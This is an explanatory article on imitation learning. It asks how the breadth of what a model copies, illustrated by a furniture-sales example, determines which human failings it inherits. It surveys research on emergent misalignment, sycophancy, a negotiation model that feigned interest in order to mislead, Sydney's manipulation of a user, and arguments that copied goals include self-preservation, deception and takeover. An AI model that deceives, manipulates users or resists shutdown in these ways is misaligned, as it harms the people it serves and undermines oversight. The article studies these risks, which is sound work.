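# How the breadth of an imitation target shapes the failures an AI model inherits

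## What an imitation target is and how broad it can be

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns a task from records of someone else doing it. It needs examples rather than a definition of success. The behaviour that training teaches a model to reproduce is its *imitation target*, and the share of a person's behaviour that the target covers is its *breadth*. A target can be as narrow as one kind of decision or as broad as everything a person writes and does in a job. Engineers have used imitation learning for driving, robotics and games, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of their writing and conversational skills this way. A model could pick up the faults of the people it copies as well as their skills, and which faults it picks up may depend on the breadth of its target.

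Many AI systems copy people, even if they aren't usually called imitators. In *How common is imitation?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who label pictures, translation systems copy translators and transcription systems copy transcribers. The main exceptions he listed were game-playing programs and reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn a high score. Christiano did not expect ordinary imitators to become dangerous as they grew; he thought they might stop working and be replaced by something else. But the systems in his examples copy something very narrow. The character of a person who labels photographs of dogs matters little, because almost none of it affects the labels.

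Suppose a company that sells office furniture wants to automate its sales work. It could train a model to predict the price a salesperson quotes for an order (the *price predictor*). It could train a model on the staff's chats with customers to write what a salesperson would write (the *chat copier*). Or it could train a model to act as the salesperson in everything, including emails to the manager, sales forecasts and private notes on each client (the *full stand-in*).

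### How a model learns to copy

The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, which Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe as turning imitation into ordinary supervised prediction. The training data are pairs: a situation, or state *s*, and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The model, written π, gives a probability to every possible action in a given state. Training adjusts the model to make one number, the loss, as small as possible. In the form that *LM-GRASP* (2026) uses, the loss is

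L = −E[log π(a|s)]

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the demonstrator actually did, averaged over the whole dataset (the E stands for that average). If a salesperson quoted $95 a chair and the price predictor had given that price a probability of 0.5, the loss on that example is 0.69. If it had given 0.05, the loss would be 3.0.

The formula doesn't distinguish good actions from bad ones. If staff quoted $95 for 70% of identical orders and $110 for the other 30%, a model that matches those frequencies has an average loss of 0.61. A model that leans towards the lower price, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a loss of 0.76, so training pushes it back towards overcharging three customers in ten. If the $110 quotes mostly went to customers who sounded uninformed, and the records show how customers sounded, the model can lower its loss further by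 learning to overcharge mostly those customers. Foster and colleagues' mathematical analysis also allows the demonstrator to follow any policy, including one that is bad at the task.

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage in making a language model, has the same form. The model reads enormous amounts of mostly human-written text and predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out the correspondence: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning. The loss becomes

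L = −E[Σ log π(next token | text so far)]

with the sum running over the tokens of a document. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often keeps this loss and changes only the text. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rely predominantly on imitation. So the chat copier and a model reading the whole internet run on the same equation. What differs is whom they copy, and in what.

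### Three axes of breadth

One axis of breadth is the range of *situations* a target covers. The price predictor's data covers one kind of moment in a sale, while the full stand-in's data also covers the end of a bad quarter, a furious client and a mistake that nobody has noticed yet. Some failings appear only in situations like these, so a dataset that leaves them out contains no examples of those failings.

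Imitation targets also differ in the number and variety of their *demonstrators*, the people whose behaviour the model copies. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in the data. The effect depends on low-temperature sampling, a setting that makes the model favour its most probable moves, so it rarely repeats a blunder that only one player would make. The same ought to apply to conduct. If one salesperson in twenty lies about stock, low-temperature sampling should mostly remove the lie, but if most of them lie, the model may lie more consistently than any of them. Pretraining is the broadest case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a language model learns to predict every type of person in its training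 text, and that the context then evokes a particular persona (a consistent pattern of behaviour that one could describe as a character), which may not be benevolent.

The remaining axis is *depth*, meaning whether the target covers only actions or also the reasons and character behind them. Ordinary chat logs are shallow. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to play human users, notes that logs record what people say but generally omit why. It adds a dataset in which users reported their own reasons and reactions, and trains the model to produce that private reasoning before each message. *Thought Cloning* (2023) uses a similar design for agents that act, in which one component imitates the demonstrator's thoughts and another picks an action given the thought.

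How deeply a model imitates a person affects what it copies. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that was trained to imitate a user's replies and picked up the user's fondness for emojis but missed the point of what the user would have said. Their alternative is to train the model to state the user's beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and manner of communicating before writing the reply. This beat the best competing methods by 16.3% on average, as scored by another language model. Shallow imitation can therefore miss a person's failings as well as their good sense. Phan and colleagues did not rely on imitating replies to reproduce awkward behaviour, such as shifting the goalposts or refusing to clarify, and trained for it separately.

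Depth in the data also differs somewhat from depth in the model. A model that predicts text well enough may have to infer motives that the text leaves unstated, because motives help predict what comes next.

The three furniture models differ along these axes, and so do the failings they could inherit.

| Model | What the data record | Human failings the data could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Price predictor | Order and customer details, then a price | Higher quotes for rushed or uninformed customers; bias by name or address |
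| Chat copier | The conversation so far, then the next message | Invented deadlines, false claims about stock, flattery, dodged questions |
| Full stand-in | Everything the salesperson saw, then everything they wrote or did, with private notes | All of these, plus padded forecasts, hidden mistakes, blame shifted to colleagues, and stated reasons for misleading a client |

The price predictor cannot lie in words because it only outputs numbers. It can still take part in manipulation, which means influencing someone by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. For example, a price that rises when the customer sounds desperate exploits a weakness. A narrower target limits the forms a failing can take, but it doesn't guarantee that the training data are free of bad behavior.

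### The model underneath the fine-tuning

In the table, the company trains each model from scratch. Hardly anyone does that now for anything involving conversation. Companies instead take a pretrained chat model and fine-tune it on their own data. "Narrow" can then describe the pretraining, the fine-tuning data, or the resulting change in the model's behaviour, and one of these can easily be narrow while another is broad. For example, a company could fine-tune a chat model only on furniture prices, so that the pretraining is very broad and the fine-tuning data are very narrow. The change in behaviour might stay within pricing or spread further. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning on harmful examples from one domain produces harmful behaviour in many others.

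A fine-tuned model is still a broad imitator, because fine-tuning mostly builds on what the model learned in pretraining. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) examined the insides of models before and after fine-tuning and found that it rarely altered their underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" on top, and a few steps of further training on a related task brought the covered-up capability back. The tasks were small and synthetic, so the result is only suggestive for large chat models.

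In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a more direct test on two real language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. They fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, then measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". The models grouped by pretraining much more than by fine-tuning data. On a standard measure of how well groups hold together, where 1 is perfect, pretraining scored 0.104 and fine-tuning data 0.028. Both scores are low, so plenty of the variation comes from other sources. But pretraining also scored higher in a second pair of models, which other people had fine-tuned.

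Current post-training, the later stages that turn a base model into an assistant, does weaken some human habits, but that does not make the underlying model narrow. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments, using 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 participants. Base models, which have had only pretraining, did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap is small but growing, from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 family to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Phan and colleagues saw a related drift in conversation. An AI agent completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users but more than 82% when leading chat models played the users, because the chat models were unrealistically cooperative customers.

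### Telling an inherited failure from one learned for the score

An *inherited failure* is bad behaviour that a model copies from what it was trained to imitate. An *objective-driven failure* is bad behaviour that a model learns because it raised its training score, whether or not anyone demonstrated it.

For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 chats in which pairs of people divided up books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. A model that only imitated these chats was a weak negotiator and too willing to compromise. The researchers then used reinforcement learning and had the model choose its messages by simulating how the rest of the conversation would score. The new version sometimes feigned interest in items it had no use for. In one chat, only the hats were worth anything to it, but it began by asking for the books as well. It then offered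 the books as a concession and got the maximum score.

The people in the data were "generally honest", in the paper's words, so this looks objective-driven. But imitation also played a part. The model was first trained to imitate these chats, and the researchers kept mixing imitation updates into its reward training so that it would not drift away from human language. Its way of talking therefore came largely from people, while the score favoured using it to mislead. A reward-trained sales model could likewise learn its repertoire from people, then come to favour the parts that earn the most commission.

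Three checks help to separate the two kinds of failure in practice.

An analyst can check whether a behaviour is in the price predictor's training data by looking. Nobody can read all of the data used in pretraining, and a stronger check is to change the data and train again. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with text about AI. Models trained on more positive accounts of AI behaviour stayed better aligned than the baselines, even after all the models went through identical post-training.

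**Does it appear before any reward training?** Sycophancy, the habit of yielding to whoever one is talking to, is a useful test case because people usually blame it on training that rewards agreement. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in four model families and found that the base models yielded to pressure from other agents at least as often in 10 of 12 comparisons. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 models through 741 training checkpoints and also found that yielding mostly predates post-training. But the pattern of which questions a model yields on formed during post-training, and two models from the same base ended up yielding on different questions.

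Passing this check does not prove that a failure was inherited, either. In one of Huang and Cai's models, yielding jumped when instruction-style data entered the training mix. This happened well before any reward was used, but also well after the model had read ordinary human writing. Other failures are copying errors that no demonstrator made and no score encouraged. Rohatgi and colleagues analyse how small mistakes compound when a model cannot fully represent what it imitates, as when a self-driving car slowly drifts off the road.

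**Does it carry human details that are useless for the score?** *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which argues that an AI assistant is best understood as a character drawn from pretraining, gives examples. Anthropic's model Claude, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would deliver in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. It is hard to see how mentioning a blazer would raise a score. Human details that could raise the score are ambiguous, especially in sales. A model that mentions its children's school fees may be echoing a human salesperson, or it may have learned that pity closes deals.

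### Ability and tendency

A model's *capabilities* are what it is able to do, and its *dispositions* are what it tends to do without being asked. Researchers who measure dispositions often call them propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* and include Machiavellianism among the 28 propensities they aim to measure. Capabilities and propensities can vary separately. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capabilities perform differently, in predictable ways, when their propensities differ. *PropensityBench* (2025), which gives models access to dangerous tools and puts them under pressure, found that general capability was largely unrelated to the tendency to misuse the tools.

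Whether copying people imports manipulation therefore depends on whether social skill includes the *ability* to manipulate and whether it includes the *tendency*. There is a fair case that it must include the ability, at least in part. A salesperson who notices that a customer is anxious about delivery dates can use the same observation to reassure them truthfully or to invent a shortage. But having the ability doesn't imply having the tendency, since plenty of people who could manipulate others mostly don't.

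The furniture company would need separate tests for the model's ability to mislead and its tendency to do so. It would test ability by asking the model for a misleading pitch and judging how well the pitch worked. For tendency, it would have the model talk to ordinary customers and count how often it misled them without being asked to. A price predictor built from scratch would fail the ability test because it can't write. A chat model fine-tuned on the same prices would probably pass, whatever the price data contained, because it learned to write persuasively in pretraining. For that model, narrow fine-tuning data can at most affect the tendency to mislead.

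## Arguments about whether copying people imports their goals

A language model learns to persuade from the writing of people who wanted something, such as a sale or a vote. Researchers disagree about whether a model that picks up these writers' skill also picks up their aims. Much of the disagreement is about what a model has to learn to predict people well, and what happens when it copies them imperfectly.

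### The case that goals come with the text

Bengio and colleagues argue that the aims do come along. Their case goes roughly like this:

1. People are agents. They have goals and choose their words and actions to reach them.
2. People are not always honest. They deceive each other to get what they want, and sometimes just to avoid trouble.
3. Human writing reflects these goals, including goals that the writer never states.
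4. A model that predicts the next word well will therefore often infer what a writer is after, and produce words that serve that goal.
5. Some goals, such as staying alive and gaining power, help with almost any other goal, so many kinds of people have them.
6. A good predictor of human text should therefore absorb self-preservation and deceit along with language and reasoning.

Few people would dispute that humans have goals and sometimes lie. The claim that predicting a goal leads to acting on it needs more defence, since a detective can predict what a thief will do without stealing anything. But a language model writes by choosing from its own predictions, so if it predicts that a salesperson would now invent a deadline, and no later training discourages this, it will invent the deadline.

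A model trained to imitate people adopts different personas in different contexts, so it doesn't acquire one fixed set of human motives. Bengio and colleagues think that some of these personas, if put in an AI's position, might deceive their users to gain freedom or avoid a shutdown. Developers can't foresee every context, and users can write prompts that defeat earlier safety training.

Asking the model to be honest only partly helps. People told to "only make true statements" still sometimes lie or get things wrong, so an accurate prediction of what they write next includes some falsehoods. A model could have perfectly calibrated probabilities for what people would write and still be an unreliable source of facts.

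Bengio and colleagues also doubt that imitation would keep a model at a human level, because the model learns from nearly everyone who writes, can use search tools, and can run as many copies that share information quickly. An ordinary human wish to stay alive could matter much more in such a system than in a salesperson.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar argument to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023). He argued that each word a person writes is a decision guided by goals, such as selling a product or winning office. He called each goal a "mode" of writing. Multilingual models learn a separate mode for each language even when the training data mix the languages, and he expected the same to happen with goals. Once something in a conversation activates a mode, the model tends to choose words that serve that goal. The modes can conflict,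 so a model might persuade one user that global warming is a serious threat and another that it is a hoax.

His example was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine using an early version of GPT-4. In a long conversation with the journalist Kevin Roose, Sydney declared its love for him, told him that he didn't love his wife, and kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes. This would count as manipulation if a person did it.

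In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell (2024) generalized the argument. He said that when a system learns to imitate something goal-driven, Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations) suggests that the imitator will contain something resembling the process that produced the data. It would then pursue for itself goals that are normal only for humans, such as marrying someone, instead of helping people achieve theirs.

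Some copied goals would be harmless or even welcome. In his talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), Russell separated common goals from indexical ones. Limiting climate change is a common goal, because everyone benefits whoever achieves it. An indexical goal refers to the person who has it. Someone who wants coffee wants to drink it themselves, and a robot that copied the goal literally would drink the coffee instead of making it for them. In the furniture company, "this office gets chairs that fit its desks" is close to a common goal, while "I earn my commission" is indexical. The full stand-in's data would contain many goals of both kinds.

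Occam's razor can also support the opposite conclusion. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimated which training passages had most affected particular replies. When a model with 52 billion parameters was asked about superintelligent AI, one influential passage discussed why a machine with a purpose would come to want to survive. The researchers concluded that imitation explained the role-play they had seen, without any need to assume planning ability. They acknowledged that the influence of real planning could be spread over so many examples that none would stand out. The study also predates today's agents, so it's better evidence about where the talk of survival came from than about what current models can plan.

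Self-preservation is a poor test of whether a model inherited its goals from people, because it has another plausible source. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) treats it as a possible side effect of pursuing goals competently, and mentions that researchers at Palisade, an AI safety group, suggest reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding may contribute. A machine can't finish its task once it is switched off, whoever it learned from. Bengio and colleagues also accept this explanation, alongside imitation. Behaviour like Sydney's, which serves no obvious task, is better evidence of copying.

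### Why a faithful imitator might still be safe from the worst outcomes

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, dispute the claim that imitators might cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of any person. Because training pushes an advanced imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, they conclude that it would very likely neither take control nor let everyone die.

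Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments to the contrary. One, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a program able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. They answer that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. A program might compute which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, but no one manufactures anything until the emails are sent. Another argument, which they draw from a story by Gwern Branwen, is that a model could predict its own actions as if they belonged to the AI in a takeover story. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so their stories don't contain a plan that would work.

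These replies are much weaker when applied to manipulation. Many novelists can write a con man whose flattery would work on a real reader, though none can write a working plan for world conquest. And when a sales model predicts what a pushy salesperson would type, a customer receives that text directly.

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is only about extinction, so it doesn't rule out an imitator that manipulates people. If anything, their reasoning suggests that a faithful imitator would sometimes do so, since salespeople exaggerate and flatter, and a model that never did would be a poor copy of them. Their paper is easy to reconcile with Bengio's on everyday failings, and Cohen is a co-author of both.

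The arguments conflict more over powerful systems. Perhaps no one has taken over the world only because no one was able to, and some people would if they could. A fast imitator running in many copies might face choices that none of its demonstrators ever had, so the data wouldn't determine what a faithful copy should do. Cohen and Hutter's point that few people would accept extinction is still somewhat reassuring here, but less so for outcomes short of extinction, because powerful people have often used their power badly.

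Choosing which people to imitate may help. In the forum thread *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested recording a group of contented, cooperative people at a computer as they respond to whatever appears on the screen. The imitation target would cover many situations but only a few people, whereas pretraining data comes from many people. Commenters worried that even such people might not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and a copy would share that weakness.

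### What can go wrong when the copy is imperfect

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitator copies people well, but the AI researcher David Krueger worried about a copy that is nearly right. People plan, so a flexible learner that prefers simple explanations will probably learn some kind of planning, but it may not learn exactly the human kind. "Do X as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do X the way a person would", including their habits and limits. For example, a model that imitates a salesperson who plans only to the end of the week could learn to plan without learning to stop there.

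Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and people visibly don't plan optimally. A rule such as "act like a human in most contexts, but optimally in contexts A, B and C" is more complicated than "act like a human". In the forum thread, Cohen made the same argument about the hypothesis that the person being imitated is a superhuman planner with some goal. For most goals, such a planner would do something drastic, like taking over the world. The person in the data never does, so the evidence quickly rules out the hypothesis.

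Krueger called this "a very good argument" but wasn't sure it was decisive. He pictured a neural network learning through a series of "aha" moments, with memorised exceptions in between. The network might discover planning before it discovers the human limits on planning, and be dangerous until then.

I think Cohen has the stronger argument about takeovers once training is well advanced, because human behaviour is so unlike a takeover. Smaller errors are harder to rule out. Suppose the furniture staff press hesitant customers but back off when someone gets upset. If only one chat in a thousand includes an upset customer, a model could copy the pressing well but the backing off badly, with little increase in its average loss. It would then be more manipulative than the people it copied, even without superhuman planning.

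Christiano raised a different problem in *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" AI is attractive because it should never do anything its user wouldn't do, but he argued that nobody can guarantee this when machines and people have different abilities. In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds in 95% of trials and knocks the pile over in the rest. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

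Suppose the robot fails in a fraction *f* of its trials. Its slow successes never match anything the person does, so on any given trial the chance that they do the same thing is

P(match) = 0.05 × f

This is highest when *f* is 1, so by that measure the best mimic knocks over the blocks every time. The user wants slow, successful stacking, which the person never demonstrated.

Something similar could happen in sales. A salesperson needs knowledge to explain which chair suits a customer's back, but can claim that only two chairs are left without knowing anything. A weak model that copies sales chats might reproduce more of the bluffing than the expertise because bluffing is easier. In the forum thread, Cohen replied that such failures come from too little data or poor prediction, and that a good predictor will learn everything it is able to learn. So the problem should shrink as models improve,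 at least for skills within their reach.

Christiano's fallback was to score how well the model's actions reproduce the intended behaviour and train the model to maximise that score. He noted that maximisation has its own problems. A company that did this would swap some risk of inherited failures for some risk of failures that come from pursuing an objective.

### Whether future systems will owe much to imitation

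Copying people could also import their decency. Byrnes (2026) argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) that language models get almost all their abilities from imitation. He thinks they aren't ruthless by default because the people they imitate mostly aren't, but he doesn't expect this to last.

Byrnes sees only two workable explanations for how an AI could do something very difficult. It could imitate people who know how, or it could be a "consequentialist", which searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants. He thinks a consequentialist AI will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent that. For example, it would turn a rule like "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He argues that superintelligence will require this kind of search, so either language models will remain imitators and a different kind of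 AI will overtake them, or developers will turn language models into consequentialists. He expects a different kind of AI, which he calls "brain-like AGI" in *Foom & Doom 2*, but he thinks superintelligence will be ruthless by default in either case.

Commenters on the essay pushed back. One pointed out that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it gets better at pursuing them. Humans also invent things by pursuing goals, and social instincts restrain most people. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box, inventing new sciences. He thinks whatever decides which ideas they keep would have to judge those ideas by their results, and that after enough centuries of this the influence of pretraining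 would fade.

The very advanced systems Byrnes has in mind differ greatly from a furniture sales model. His essay doesn't estimate how much reward training would weaken what a model learned from people, which a company fine-tuning a chat model would need to know. But if he's right, the most serious failures of those advanced systems will be objective-driven, and narrowing the imitation target won't prevent them.

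### Many characters and one Assistant

Bengio and Russell both describe models that can write in the voices of many different people. Marks and colleagues add an account of later training in what they call the persona selection model. They say that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits explain most of what users see.

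In one of their examples, a base model continues a story about Linda, who has asked her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. In the continuation, David secretly wants the job himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent David's motive for betraying her. The model's ability to portray the betrayal doesn't imply that the Assistant is disposed to betray anyone, because David is a different character.

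One way to write the idea down is as a mixture of characters:

p(a|s) = Σ p(z|s) p(a|s,z)

Here *s* is the text so far, *a* is what comes next, and *z* is a character who might be writing. p(z|s) is how likely this character is to be the writer, and p(a|s,z) is how likely that character is to write *a*. The sum runs over all the characters. Russell's modes fit the same formula if *z* stands for a goal instead of a whole character.

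On this view, pretraining supplies the characters, and prompts and fine-tuning mostly change how much weight each one gets. That explains how narrow data could have broad effects. Changing the weight of a character affects every situation where the characters would behave differently, including situations absent from the fine-tuning data.

Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give this response to this input. Training on that example should then make the Assistant more like that character. The shift resembles a Bayesian update, which raises the probability of explanations that make the evidence more likely.

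Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and 99% that it is good. A user asks for some ordinary code, and the training example answers with code that has a hidden security hole. A malicious author would write this 90% of the time and a good author 1% of the time. Then

p(malicious | insecure code) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.48

A second example of the same kind raises the probability to about 99%. Suppose a malicious author would give harmful medical advice half the time, and a good author one time in a thousand. The model's medical advice then gets much worse, even though the training examples contained only code.

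| Training examples | Probability that the Assistant is malicious | Chance of harmful medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.6% |
| One answer with unrequested insecure code | 48% | 24% |
| Two answers with unrequested insecure code | 99% | 49% |
| Two answers with insecure code that the user asked for | 1% | 0.6% |

*All the numbers are illustrative.*

In the last row, the user has asked for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security. Both authors would comply, so the example gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting. In emergent misalignment, training on insecure code has led models to say they want to harm humans. Inoculation prompting limits the damage by changing the request in the training data.

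The result depends heavily on which characters are available. We can add a careless programmer who means no harm but writes insecure code half the time. If the starting probabilities are 90% for the good author, 9% for the careless programmer and 1% for the malicious one, the same two examples of unrequested insecure code raise the careless programmer to 73% and the malicious one to only 26%. The price predictor's data might be even more ambiguous, because a higher quote for a rushed customer could come from a greedy salesperson or from an ordinary surcharge for fast delivery. If a company fine-tuned a chat model on those prices, the prices might provide little evidence about the Assistant's character.

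Marks and colleagues consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is literally this kind of conditioning. A real network also changes in many small steps, and wouldn't normally go from 1% to 99% after two examples. In one of their experiments, a user promises to flip a coin, then ask for a simple calculation about dice if it lands heads, or a program to help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. When asked to continue the user's words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model it came from typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

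If post-training had only updated the model's beliefs about the Assistant, the model should still have expected a user's coin to be fair. It did not, so post-training changed something more, though the Assistant's preferences may simply have affected how the model predicted the rest of the text. Studies differ on how much new ability post-training adds. In one, language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

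### How much the Assistant explains

If the persona selection model were complete, developers could make an AI assistant safe by giving the Assistant persona good intentions. Marks and colleagues aren't sure it is complete and describe a range of views on the question.

In the "shoggoth" view, named after a tentacled monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a role it might one day drop. In the opposite view, called the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator and only the characters it simulates have goals. In the intermediate "router" view, post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing characters, and its choices can serve a goal that none of the characters has.

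The router view matters most for manipulation, because it allows a model to deceive without simulating a deceptive character. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge ends in 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

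A sales model trained for commission could likewise use charm, becoming a warm friend to lonely customers and a stern expert to nervous ones. Each character might be sincere, even though the model switches between them to make sales. A test of the Assistant's honesty in ordinary conversation could miss this.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. Post-trained models often behave like plain text predictors outside the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 received, as raw text, a request for a poem about cats, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file. That counts against a strong shoggoth view, since no hidden goal appears when the model isn't playing the assistant. The coin experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view, in which the network remains a pure predictor.

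There are also general reasons to expect an AI model's goal-directed behaviour to come mostly from the human characters it can simulate. A network that can already simulate helpful people can easily satisfy its post-training by doing so, and learning often reuses existing abilities. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without human characters, as it did in programs that learned Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues think that much larger amounts of post-training could produce more behaviour of this kind. They hadn't noticed their model of AI behaviour becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe that as an intuition and not a measurement.

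### Predictions that evidence can test

These accounts make different predictions about narrow imitation targets. A model trained from scratch only on prices or steering angles has not learned to imitate human characters, so its inherited failures should stay within that task. A chat model fine-tuned on equally narrow data has already learned to do so. If the persona selection model is right, the chat model's bad behaviour should spread to other tasks when the examples suggest a bad author, whatever their subject, and spread much less when the request gives an innocent reason for the same behaviour.

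By Cohen and Hutter's argument, a faithful imitator should manipulate people about as often as its demonstrators did in the same situations. If a model manipulates people much more often than its demonstrators did, the cause could be imperfect copying of the kind that worried Krueger and Christiano, or reward training.

Comparing a model's behavior across conversations should help to separate those causes. Russell's modes would come and go with the context and could contradict each other. A habit that a model learned because it raised a score should keep favoring that score, even in conversations where no human would behave that way. If Byrnes is right, such failures should become more common as reward training makes up a larger share of total training.

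The network's internal features can help show whether bad behaviour comes from the characters a model plays. If the Assistant deceives as a deceitful character would, the features that respond to deceitful people in ordinary text should also be active when it deceives a user, and suppressing them should make it more honest. If the deception instead comes from a router that only switches between sincere characters, those features could stay inactive while the user is misled.

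## Systems that copy people at a single task

Models trained from scratch to copy people at a single task, such as steering a car or picking chess moves, inherit human failings that are mostly confined to that task. But these models also fail in ways their demonstrators never did, and some narrow tasks offer many opportunities for deceit.

### Small errors that grow

Suppose an engineer trains a model to steer from recordings of careful drivers. The drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost no examples of what to do with two wheels on the verge. When the model makes a slight error, the car drifts, and the view of the road becomes a little unlike anything in the training data. The model's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes the car further off course. Engineers call this *compounding error*.

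Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let ε be the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator's choice in a situation the demonstrator would have met, and let T be the number of steps in the task. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

cost of the model ≤ cost of the demonstrator + εT²

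Roughly, the model makes εT mistakes, and each can spoil up to T steps, so as many as εT² steps can go wrong. With ε = 1% and T = 100, that is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, or every step. For some tasks, the number of spoiled steps does grow with T².

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a simple picture of how one mistake can ruin the rest of a task. If a model errs with probability ε at each step on the demonstrator's own data, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If it then gets every later step wrong too, it loses T − t + 1 of the task's T steps. Under these assumptions, a model that is right 99% of the time on the demonstrator's data loses an average of about 37 steps in a 100-step task.

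Ross and colleagues proposed an interactive correction method called DAgger as a remedy. The model drives, an expert records what they would have done in each situation the model reached, and the engineer adds those answers to the data and retrains. After enough rounds the extra cost is roughly uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a step, u is 1 and the extra cost in the example is about one step. When a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

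| Steps in the task (T) | Upper bound, εT² | Lost for good after the first mistake | Each mistake costs one step, εT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |

*Extra cost in steps when ε is 1%.*

Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that plain behaviour cloning often avoids the quadratic growth that researchers had long associated with it. Until the model first departs from the demonstrator, the two are in exactly the same situations, so the chance of departing at any point in a run depends only on situations that the recordings cover. Training with the logarithmic loss on n recorded runs makes that chance shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. A departure can cause errors on at most T steps, so the expected number of extra errors grows with T rather than T². This is consistent with the table, which holds the error rate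 per step fixed, while the new result describes how fast errors fall as demonstrations accumulate.

This result holds only if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent the demonstrator's behaviour, and the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. When the demonstrator's choices vary, as when sales staff quote $95 to one customer and $110 to the next for the same order, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

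*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as a robot's steering angle, a simple, smooth imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. With discrete actions, such as words or chess moves, the error grows at most polynomially. In the continuous case, committing to several actions at a time helps, as does choosing actions in a more complicated random way.

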